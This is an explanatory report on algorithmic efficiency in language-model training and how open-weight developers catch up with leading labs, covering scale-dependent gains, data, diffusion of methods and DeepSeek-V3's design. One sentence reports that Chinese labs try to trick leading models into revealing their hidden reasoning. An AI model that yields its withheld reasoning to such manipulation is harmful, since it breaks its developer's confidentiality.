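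These savings didn't multiply. Based on the separate tests, putting four old components back at once should have made the model 3.43 times less efficient, but it became only 1.33 times less efficient. Old components seem to work better with each other than with new ones. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the savings reported in the paper introducing a method are usually larger than those measured in later comparisons. A developer who adopts ten methods, each reported to give a 1.2-fold gain, should therefore expect much less than a sixfold gain in total.

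The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers of different sizes. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A Transformer with the four old components had almost the same exponent as the modern one, so the later refinements save roughly the same share of compute at every scale in the experiments.

The team calculated that the benefit of a second improvement, a better balance between model size and training data, also depends on scale. In 2020, an influential paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times the data. In 2022, the DeepMind team that built the Chinchilla model showed that model size and data should grow about equally.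 This correction saves very little compute at 10²⁰ FLOP, but reduces the compute needed nearly tenfold at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The team extrapolates its results to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which it uses as the compute frontier for 2025. At that scale, it estimates that the full set of improvements makes training 21,400 times as efficient as it would be with an LSTM. The switch to the Transformer contributes 846-fold and the Chinchilla correction nearly tenfold. Together, these two changes account for 91% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which the team uses because gains multiply. For 2012 to 2023 alone, the team estimates a gain of 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year.

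These totals extrapolate across at least five orders of magnitude of compute that nobody tested. The training runs used between 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷, as Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's essay. The paper's sensitivity analysis starts from a 2023 total of 3,360-fold, about half the figure in the main text. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even when the curves are held to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Without that constraint, the total ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold.

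The LSTMs may also have been poorly tuned, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a standard LSTM setting, improved a small model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, so other choices could matter as well. A better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper scaling curve, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage. The figure of 846 is much less secure than the finding that the advantage grows with compute, which seems credible because the team measured it directly within their range and an earlier study of speech models found the same.

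### What a follower gains, and when

Scale dependence weakens the premise that followers can use new methods with much less compute, but less than it first appears to. Suppose a leader with 10²⁵ FLOP and a follower with 10²⁴ both switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The leader saves more, so the gap between them, measured by the compute an LSTM would need to match each model, widens from tenfold to about 24-fold. But once the follower has 10²⁵ FLOP, it gets the same saving the leader got and can train the same model. If its compute grows threefold a year, that takes about two years, just as it would with a method that saved the same proportion of compute at every scale.

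A developer with less compute can match a leading model sooner only if the compute needed to train that model falls in the meantime. A scale-dependent method lowers the compute needed for a given capability once, when developers adopt it. After that, its advantage grows only relative to models that nobody trains any more. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger Transformers built by identical methods, whose efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but doesn't rise at all when compared with a standard Transformer.

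Practically every model in the data from 2023 to 2025 was already a Transformer, so adoption of the Transformer can't explain why the compute needed for a fixed score kept falling in those years. It may explain much of the progress in studies that go back to 2012. Those studies treat efficiency as a function of the date, so the effect of larger training runs can look like a steady supply of new ideas.

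A developer whose compute stayed fixed would have gained far less efficiency than one whose compute grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the same paper to compare two scenarios from 2017 to 2025. With the actual growth in compute, efficiency rises 21,400-fold and doubles about every seven months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rises 155-fold and doubles about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from switching to the Transformer, so a developer already using it would have gained little.

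Most serious open-weight developers have enough compute to benefit from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, both of which are public. The two Alibaba models that MIRI compared used about 8 × 10²³ and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far above the scales at which these methods begin to save compute. When a method's savings depend on scale, a follower with such a budget loses part of them, while a university group working at 10¹⁸ FLOP might see no reason to adopt the method.

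Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3, are a more current example. They save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold saving from this design, based on earlier papers. Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute, reaching sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. These two estimates are too far apart to support a precise figure, but either saving would make the design valuable to a developer with a fraction of the leader's compute.

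### What the estimates count

If the improvements since the Transformer are mostly small, something else must explain why matching an existing model now takes so much less compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes sorts the possible explanations by the kind of work involved. His first category is the core learning algorithm, including the architecture and the optimizer. He thinks changes in this category, apart from the Transformer itself, have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. A developer with less compute can usually copy such changes from a paper.

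Another category of gains comes from engineering for a particular setup, such as splitting a model across thousands of chips or using numbers with fewer digits. Byrnes thinks this can be much more efficient than a careless first attempt, perhaps twentyfold, but the gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. They are also easy to count twice. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, drops to 40% because they are harder to coordinate, and then works its way back to 60%. An engineer may call the recovery a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but from outside, the developer has more compute and uses it as well as before. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain a year includes some recoveries like this, though Byrnes admits he has no experience training language models.

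This engineering helps a follower less than the size of the efficiency gain suggests. Code tuned for one cluster may not suit a follower with different chips, and a follower with a smaller cluster doesn't have some of the problems the code solves. Other techniques make long inputs practical, and Byrnes considers them important but can't quantify their effect. His last two categories are better data and changes that efficiency figures don't measure well, such as training models to reason.

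### Better data

Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for a large part of the gain. He points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger collection with a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which is much closer to what benchmarks test. Millidge compares this to coaching a child for an exam. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures performance on those.

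Millidge acknowledged that he had no detailed evidence, and he proposed a test in which old and new model designs are trained on old and new data with the same compute. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel also doubted that models had become much better at learning from a given amount of data. A few months later, Patel's blog published an experiment very similar to the one Millidge had proposed.

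*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compared public model designs and bodies of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The designs ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the texts from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. The researchers trained models on the combinations of design and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest to the newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and switching from the oldest to the newest design reduced it 3.7-fold.

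Multiplying the separate gains from design and data would give a 44-fold improvement, but the newest design and data together were only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest, an improvement of 1.57-fold a year. As with the components of the Transformer, the separate gains overstate the combined gain. The benchmarks also favour educational web text, and the researchers warn that very different data could do better on tests of coding or problem-solving.

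Gundlach partly disagrees with the emphasis on data quality, because some of the gain comes from using data better. OpenAI probably trained GPT-2 on the same small dataset ten times or more, while people reproducing the model today go through a larger one once. He suspects that quality alone, at a fixed dataset size, improved efficiency two- to fourfold over the period. He finds the data explanation more convincing for specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems.

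The benefit of better data may even shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, whereas a large one can absorb it and still learn from the useful text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a huge compute budget must repeat it many times. Forethought cites a paper which found that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. If that holds generally, filtering gives developers with less compute a relative advantage. The changes to model design also kept very large training runs stable and within the chips' memory. The experiment's 3.7-fold figure mostly leaves out this benefit, which goes mainly to the developers with the most compute.

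Ho doubts that either data or scale dependence fully explains the measured rates. He notes that models improved in the year before his February 2026 essay without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by data than by scale dependence. Data also seems the more likely explanation for the catch-up rate, because better data can repeatedly lower the compute needed for the same capability.

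How easily a follower can copy these gains depends on whether the data is public. Every text collection in the 2026 experiment is, so a follower can download the results of years of filtering. But leaders also pay for material they don't publish. According to Millidge, the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI laboratories as far as he could tell. Laboratories also buy replicas of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb in which models practise tasks. A follower with a tenth of the compute doesn't get such material for a tenth of the price, and has a much smaller business over which to spread the cost. Followers may produce a cheaper substitute using a stronger model's outputs.

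### The compute needed to find and test a method

Followers can also develop their own methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute this takes. It lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and for each one adds up the compute used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it.

Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. All the training runs in the original Transformer paper together took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could repeat them in little more than a day. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and a short test is enough. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides the memory for training among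 many chips, required the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A developer limited to eight H100s, or to the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2, could have developed about half of the innovations.

Barnett concludes that American limits on chip exports are unlikely to slow the development of better algorithms in rival countries. But the compute used to develop an innovation grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that used almost none. If that growth continued, the median innovation would require 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cluster of that size could run the experiments in about a month at 40% of peak speed. A company like DeepSeek could afford this, but most universities could not.

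His totals are a lower bound on what the developers spent, because they omit failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that closed laboratories keep private. The later tests may be the most serious omission. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Some ideas also work only at larger scale. Training a model of GPT-2's size to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, so a developer limited to such models would have had no reason to pursue it.

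The Chinchilla correction was much harder to discover than to copy. Byrnes suggests that it took until 2022 partly because finding the error required many very large training runs. Other developers can apply the result once they know the ratio of training data to model size. Forethought argues more generally that scale-dependent methods become easier to discover as compute grows, since a hundredfold improvement stands out even when researchers implement it badly. Leaders should therefore tend to find these methods first. A follower that learns one of them works at large scale can skip the most expensive part of the research, even if it still has to make the method work on its own systems.

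Automated search could reduce the resources needed to discover new training methods. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly proposes and tests such methods. A complete search took thousands of GPU-hours for language-model pre-training, or several hours on a cluster of 1,000 chips, and hundreds of GPU-hours for reinforcement-learning algorithms. The system saves compute by testing most candidates on small subsets of the data and fully training only those that do well. This lets developers with less compute run such a search, but the system could discard methods whose benefits appear only in larger runs.

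### Scarcity as a spur to efficiency

Some people think a shortage of chips helps followers by forcing them to find more efficient designs, and Barnett considers this plausible. He expects researchers with little compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit small budgets. His study can't test this, because the innovations it covers mostly come from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations he lists for its V3 model. This may be some evidence for the idea, but he warns that developers tend to cite their own work.

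DeepSeek's designs show that a company with limited hardware can produce valuable methods, but not that it produced more of them because its hardware was limited. The many companies that had few chips and invented nothing attract less attention. Lin Junyang complained in Beijing that current projects left Chinese teams little compute for exploration, which suggests the opposite effect. A shortage may push researchers towards savings they can test with little compute while keeping them from work that needs large experiments.

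A shortage of compute may lead a developer to a better design, but publishing it gives the leader the same method. If that method saves more in larger training runs, the leader gains more than the inventor. Scarcity is more likely to narrow the gap if it leads followers to methods that save less in larger runs. Data filtering may be one such method.

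## How methods reach followers through papers, replication and staff

A follower can read about a leader's method, work it out from hints, or hire someone who has used it. China's main open-weight developers publish long technical reports, so competitors can usually learn their methods by reading. OpenAI published very little about how it trained o1, its first reasoning model, so other developers had to work out most of the method themselves.

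### Papers and code

In *GLM-5* (2026), Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University describe an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters that relies heavily on methods developed elsewhere. Two of DeepSeek's designs make its attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, more efficient. The model also uses multi-token prediction, which came from researchers at Meta and which DeepSeek used before Zhipu did. Zhipu trained the model with Muon, an optimizer published by Keller Jordan, who founded the NanoGPT speedrun.

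DeepSeek borrows as well. It adopted Muon and reworked ByteDance's hyper-connections design for the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The architecture in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) builds on YOCO, a 2024 design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua. Moonshot AI draws on both DeepSeek's work and its own for its latest model, described in *Kimi K3* (2026).

The table gives the time from a method's first publication to its use in a large model by another developer.

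| Method | What it does | First publication | Later use | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several coming tokens at once | Meta, April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 8 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Keeps a compressed record of earlier tokens to save memory | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 |
| YOCO | Lets the upper half of the layers reuse the lower half's record of earlier tokens | Microsoft and Tsinghua, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, September 2026 | 28 |
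| Hyper-connections | Carries several parallel streams of values between layers instead of one | ByteDance, September 2024 | DeepSeek-V4, by June 2026 | Up to 21 |
| Muon | Evens out each update to a matrix of parameters | Jordan, late 2024 | GLM-4.5, July 2025 | About 8 |
| DeepSeek sparse attention | Limits attention to the earlier tokens that seem most relevant | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | GLM-5, February 2026 | About 5 |
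| Head-wise Muon | Applies Muon separately to each attention head | GLM-5, February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 |

The median interval is eight months, counted from publication. The diffusion delay starts when a leader first uses a method, which may be much earlier. None of the seven methods came from a closed laboratory's flagship model. Meta, Microsoft and ByteDance published theirs as ordinary research, and the others came from Jordan and open-weight developers. The table is therefore evidence of how quickly developers adopt public methods, not of how long a leader's methods stay private.

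The longest intervals probably depended more on when followers needed a method than on how long they took to understand it. YOCO reduces the computing resources a model needs to read long inputs. DeepSeek adopted the idea after AI agents had made this demand a serious problem, because their frequent use of software tools produces a lot of text for the model to read.

A published method can also fail at first in a new setting. When Zhipu combined latent attention with Muon, the model did worse than one with an older, less compact form of attention. It scored 48.9 against 53.3 on the reasoning test BBH, and 33.5 against 38.5 on the coding test HumanEval. Zhipu's engineers then split the large matrices that Muon updates into smaller ones, one for each attention head, which raised the scores to 51.8 and 36.7. They describe this as matching the older design, although it was still slightly behind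 on both tests. They also changed the number and size of the attention heads, because DeepSeek had chosen the original values to suit Nvidia's H800 chip and Zhipu considered them wrong for other hardware.

Sparse attention was easier to adopt. DeepSeek had shown how to add it to a model already trained with ordinary attention, so Zhipu didn't have to restart training. DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens to make the change, and Zhipu found that 20 billion were enough. Zhipu also tried four alternatives on a model with nine billion parameters, training each on 190 billion tokens. Judging by those numbers, the four trials together took about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the roughly 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train GLM-5. These are only the experiments that Zhipu chose to report, but they suggest that testing a well-documented method can take little compute.

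DeepSeek had to fix hyper-connections before it could use them. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its result to a single stream of values that runs through the whole model. Hyper-connections use several streams instead, and a matrix of learned weights mixes them at each layer. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. It solved this by allowing no negative numbers in the mixing matrix and making every row and column sum to one, so that the matrix can average the streams but can't amplify them. DeepSeek published this fix too, and *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) already cites at least three further papers on hyper-connections.

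Reports can even pass on individual settings that would otherwise take experiments to find. In V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek multiplies the learning rate for one group of parameters by 0.18 and notes that this is close to the 0.2 Moonshot published for an earlier model.

Released parameters reveal more, because the accompanying files specify the architecture exactly. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) uses Kimi K3's files to count its 93 layers, of which 24 use a variant of DeepSeek's latent attention and 69 use Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention. Kimi Delta Attention is a finer-grained version of Gated DeltaNet, a published method (*Linear Attention Architectures*, 2026). Moonshot released its report on 27 July 2026, and by 3 August SemiAnalysis had published an explanation of the design, *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot says the new architecture and better data together made training about 2.5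 times as efficient as it was for Kimi K2 a year earlier.

A newcomer can build a very large model mostly from published components. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 688 billion parameters, developed under a South Korean government programme. The model's designers chose components that had already worked in other large models, and they chose 64 attention heads partly because of the Kimi team's published results.

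Data remains harder to copy than architecture. DeepSeek writes that all the substantial changes in the post-training of V4.1-Flash were in the data, and that it used no new algorithm. To produce the data, it built automated systems that generate tasks and the simulated environments where the model practises them.

Benchmark results also suggest that much of the knowledge about efficient training stays inside companies. After adjusting for compute and release date, Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. If developers could learn everything from papers, such differences should be small. But the estimates also include the effects of better data and help from stronger models, so the differences don't necessarily come from secret algorithms. The estimates also rely on a single benchmark,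 which favours developers who trained models on similar questions.

### Working out a method from hints

One of the clearest cases of replication from partial information comes from biology. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. An academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months. The team published its paper on 15 July 2021, the same day DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2.

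Anson Ho writes in an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI that the academics knew AlphaFold 2 used attention, that it used one network to turn a set of related protein sequences into a finished structure, and that its final stage handled rotations of the molecule consistently. They didn't know the specific architecture, the quantities that training minimised, or DeepMind's other training techniques.

RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2% on average TM-score, which measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. Ho read these numbers off a chart, so they are approximate. The outline was evidently enough for RoseTTAFold to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy. But RoseTTAFold fell about 20 points short of a perfect score and AlphaFold 2 about 10, so the missing details accounted for roughly half of RoseTTAFold's error.

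It is less clear whether the academics also saved compute. Ho estimates 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for RoseTTAFold and 3 × 10²¹ for AlphaFold 2. His estimate for RoseTTAFold appears to use the ordinary 16-bit speed of Nvidia's V100 chips. The chips' tensor cores, circuits designed for this kind of arithmetic, are about four times as fast. If the team used them equally well, the total would be nearly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twice AlphaFold 2's.

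The path from o1 to DeepSeek-R1 was similar, except that the general direction was public before o1 appeared. Cloutier and colleagues mention an OpenAI paper on rewarding a model for individual steps of reasoning, and OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, who had built poker programs that search ahead before they act. They write that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on using more computation when a model answers.

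OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and confirmed that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The company also showed that scores rose with more of this training and with longer reasoning. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the model's full reasoning.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), so the interval was a little over four months. In that time DeepSeek had to find out which kind of reinforcement learning worked. Its report on R1 describes failed attempts to reward individual steps and to search through a tree of partial answers, both popular guesses about how o1 worked. DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method, rewarding the model mainly for correct final answers,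 which a program could check. It used GRPO, an algorithm it had published in February 2024, which samples several answers to the same question and makes the model more likely to produce those that score above the group's average.

Ho cites estimates of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1's training, which is much more speculative, and 4 × 10²⁴ for R1's. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that post-training added relatively little, so the difference is mostly between the two base models. It doesn't show that DeepSeek reproduced the reasoning training with a tenth of the compute.

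Reproducing o1's basic method seems to have taken four months, but matching its performance took at least four more. On Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, open-weight models caught up with o1-preview in May 2025, eight and a half months after its release, when DeepSeek updated R1. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models were still behind o1 after 11 months on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

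Knowing that something works helps so much partly because it changes how much a laboratory is willing to spend. Suppose an approach would cost $50 million to develop and would be worth $200 million if it succeeded. A laboratory that gives it a one-in-five chance expects to gain $40 million, which is less than the cost. If a competitor then demonstrates the result, the laboratory might raise its estimate to four in five, which makes the expected gain $160 million. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had done it.

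The demonstration also gives researchers a reason to continue after a failure. When step-by-step rewards didn't work, DeepSeek could infer that its approach was at fault rather than the goal. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast on open-weight models, Lambert and Brand repeat a similar explanation from a Kimi engineer, who said that it helps to be trying to catch up rather than push the frontier.

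Ho has heard a rumour that Anthropic, which already had the staff and compute of a leading lab, reproduced reasoning training within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic took far longer to turn the method into a product than to reproduce it.

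### Staff and trade secrets

People who change jobs can pass on things that reports leave out, such as which experiments failed and why. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) studied AI staff who moved between companies and found that they brought larger productivity gains when they came from firms with flat hierarchies and fast experimentation, where one person sees more of the whole process. The study doesn't look specifically at AI laboratories, so it is only indirect evidence here.

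Several open-weight developers have staff who came from the leading labs. Former researchers from Meta and DeepMind founded the French developer Mistral AI in 2023, and Ho notes that people have since moved there from OpenAI. Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI before joining Tencent. Brand thinks Tencent, under its new leadership, has produced a very competent open-weight model with about 250 billion parameters, and he expects a larger one to surprise people. Outsiders cannot tell how much what Yao learned at OpenAI contributed to Tencent's progress.

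Even excellent staff can take a long time to build a competitive model, as Thinking Machines Lab shows. Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched the company in early 2025 with a number of former colleagues. It released its first model, the open-weight Inkling, about a year and a half later. Inkling has a trillion parameters, and Lambert describes its scores as decent but not at the frontier. The company also had other aims, including a model that customers can easily adapt, so this isn't a pure test of how quickly skilled staff can catch up. Still, American developers of open-weight models have told Lambert that they struggle to beat the Chinese models on their internal tests. He attributes this to the expertise that an institution builds up over many models, which one or two new employees can't fully bring with them.

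Staff also take knowledge to the leaders. Brown came to OpenAI from Meta, then the most prominent open-weight developer, and his hiring was one of the public signs that OpenAI was working on reasoning. The leaders also pay more, which favours such moves. Ho puts a junior research scientist's salary at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leaders' salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. He thinks this partly explains why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

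Hiring by an open-weight developer doesn't necessarily benefit open-weight models. Meta recruited heavily for its new superintelligence group in 2025. By April 2026, according to Ho, it reportedly planned to release its next model as a closed model and offer open versions only eventually.

Some transfers have led to court cases. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying confidential files on the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok chatbot before accepting a job at OpenAI.

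Both cases are about copied files, which lawyers can trace. A researcher who remembers that an idea failed at large scale leaves no such evidence, and employers can do little to stop that person from using the lesson elsewhere. Neither case involves a claim that an open-weight developer took a leader's training method. The cases show that companies value this knowledge, but they are poor evidence of how much of it reaches open-weight developers.

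### Secrecy and the length of the delay

Since o1, leaders have also been able to hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI gave o1's users a summary instead of the full text. Hiding the full text deprives competitors of useful training examples and a guide to how the model works. Lambert says that Chinese laboratories try to trick the leaders' models into revealing their reasoning. DeepSeek, by contrast, let users read R1's reasoning in full.

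Leaders can also delay or limit access to the model itself. Brand expects the most capable models to become less accessible, as has begun to happen with models strong in cybersecurity and biology. Followers can still learn what is possible from an announcement, but they have less to examine.

Followers have even less to work from before a model is announced. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They calculate that even if Anthropic's Mythos finished training as early as mid-February, Fable 5 came out only 114 days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how long it had been using o1's methods before it announced the model in September 2024. If OpenAI waited as long as it did with GPT-4, those methods took more than 11 months to reach R1, rather than the four months between the two releases.

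Evidence on whether the delay is growing or shrinking is limited. In the table, the two newest methods took about five months to reach another developer, while the older ones took eight to 28 months. But a method published in September 2025 could not have taken 28 months by late 2026, so the table omits recent methods that will be slow to spread. This omission exaggerates any decline in the delay.

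Other evidence suggests that the delay is getting shorter. Brand says that Zhipu now releases a new model every month or two, so a method that arrives too late for one model can go into the next. Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models took 4.8 and 6 months to match the first models of the agentic era, compared with 8.5 months to match o1-preview. If the developers of those open-weight models needed the leaders' methods, they must have had them working within that time. But they may have reached the same scores another way, such as by training on the leaders' outputs.

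Greater secrecy could reverse this. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up as methods improve for everyone. It acknowledges that followers could progress much more slowly if leaders kept their innovations private, but argues that followers would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress was still shared. The long run could be many years, so this argument doesn't support a forecast of quick catch-up.

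The supply of public methods also depends on open-weight developers, who may become less open. Ho points out that Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024, although in July 2026 the company announced that its next large model would be open-weight.

### Spillovers in both directions

Ho doubts that replication can do much to close a tenfold compute gap, mainly because leaders can copy followers just as easily, and more easily when the follower publishes its model. The methods in the table support his argument, since leaders could read about each one on the day it was published. Leaders don't disclose which of these methods they use, so outsiders can't count how often they copy followers.

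The exchange may be even less favourable to followers than Ho suggests. DeepSeek releases a detailed report and the model's parameters, while OpenAI releases only an announcement and a few graphs. Followers do get more proof that an approach works, because leaders usually reach a new level of capability first, and that proof was very valuable in the case of o1.

Ho also objects that catching up takes time. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would need a new training run, which he estimates would take perhaps three months, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. He adds that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy what works.

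Some methods need a full training run. An optimizer such as Muon can save compute only on training that hasn't happened yet, and DeepSeek built hyper-connections into V4 from the start. But Zhipu added sparse attention near the end of GLM-5's training, and DeepSeek built R1 on a base model it had released a month earlier. For methods like these, three months is too long an estimate for the training but still a reasonable guide to the whole process, because no method in the table reached another developer's large model in much less than five months.

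A delay of that length sets a follower back less than its shortage of compute does. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a follower whose methods are five months old needs about 1.6 times as much compute as the leader to train the same model, and one whose methods are 14 months old needs about 3.6 times as much. Instant copying would remove that handicap but not the tenfold gap in compute. Mertens and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to the amount of compute and find that private methods matter much more for small models.

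## How DeepSeek-V3 reduced the cost of its training run

People who think better methods can make up for a shortage of chips usually point to DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024. DeepSeek trained it in under two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Meta had used a cluster of more than 16,000 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, which Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes as the best open-weight model before V3. DeepSeek put the cost of its run at about $5.6 million, but critics say this omits most of what the company spent. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company later trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as V3, and used sparse attention for most of the run.

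DeepSeek described its methods in unusual detail in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and some of its engineers explained the hardware side in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). Only one of the methods, mixture of experts, greatly reduces the number of operations. The others reduce memory use, data traffic or idle time, or are meant to help the model learn more from each token.

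### Using a small part of a large model

An ordinary, "dense" model uses nearly all of its parameters to process each token. The formula for training compute is 6*ND*, where *N* counts only the parameters that each token uses and *D* is the number of training tokens. Each of those parameters requires six operations per token, two on the forward pass, which produces a prediction, and four on the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters.

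V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step and a feed-forward network, which processes tokens one at a time and usually holds most of the layer's parameters. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced this network with 257 small ones, called experts. The same one processes every token. A small learned component, the router, scores the other 256 for each token, and only the eight with the highest scores process it. Epoch AI calculated from V3's published configuration that the routed experts in all 58 layers hold 653 billion of the parameters.

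DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training compute was

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With all 671 billion parameters active, the same run would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 18 times as much. That ratio overstates V3's efficiency gain, because a dense model of that size would probably have been better. The true saving depends on how much compute a dense model would need to match V3, and DeepSeek didn't train one for comparison.

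Mixture of experts also saves no memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. Even at one byte per parameter, V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte H800s can hold.

The design works only if the experts share the work fairly evenly. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 routed experts over 64 chips in eight servers, four to a chip. If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the other chips have to wait for the ones holding those experts, and the rarely used experts get little training. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use, called an auxiliary loss, to the training objective. A strong penalty can make the model worse by sending tokens away from the experts that would process them best.

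DeepSeek mostly replaced the penalty with an adjustable bias for each expert. Each token is processed by the eight experts with the highest *s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, where *s*ᵢ is the router's score for expert *i* and *b*ᵢ is that expert's bias. The model then combines their outputs using weights based only on *s*ᵢ. After each training step, the training program lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount. This changes which experts process a token without adding a competing goal to the training. DeepSeek kept only a very weak penalty, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

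### Tests of load balancing and multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction is also meant to help the model learn more from the same text. DeepSeek added a module to V3 that predicts the token after the next one, so the model trains on two predictions at each position in the text. The module adds computation, so it saves compute overall only if the model learns enough from the extra predictions.

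DeepSeek tested both changes with ablations, experiments that compare a model with and without one component. The larger test models had 229 billion parameters, of which 21 billion were active. DeepSeek trained them on 578 billion tokens for the load-balancing test and 540 billion for multi-token prediction. The table shows some of the results from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*.

| Test | Balancing by penalty | Balancing by bias | Next token only | Multi-token prediction |
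|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.656 | 0.652 | 0.658 | 0.657 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 68.3 | 67.2 | 67.5 | 66.6 |
| BBH, reasoning | 66.7 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 70.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 70.7 | 74.5 | 72.3 | 74.0 |
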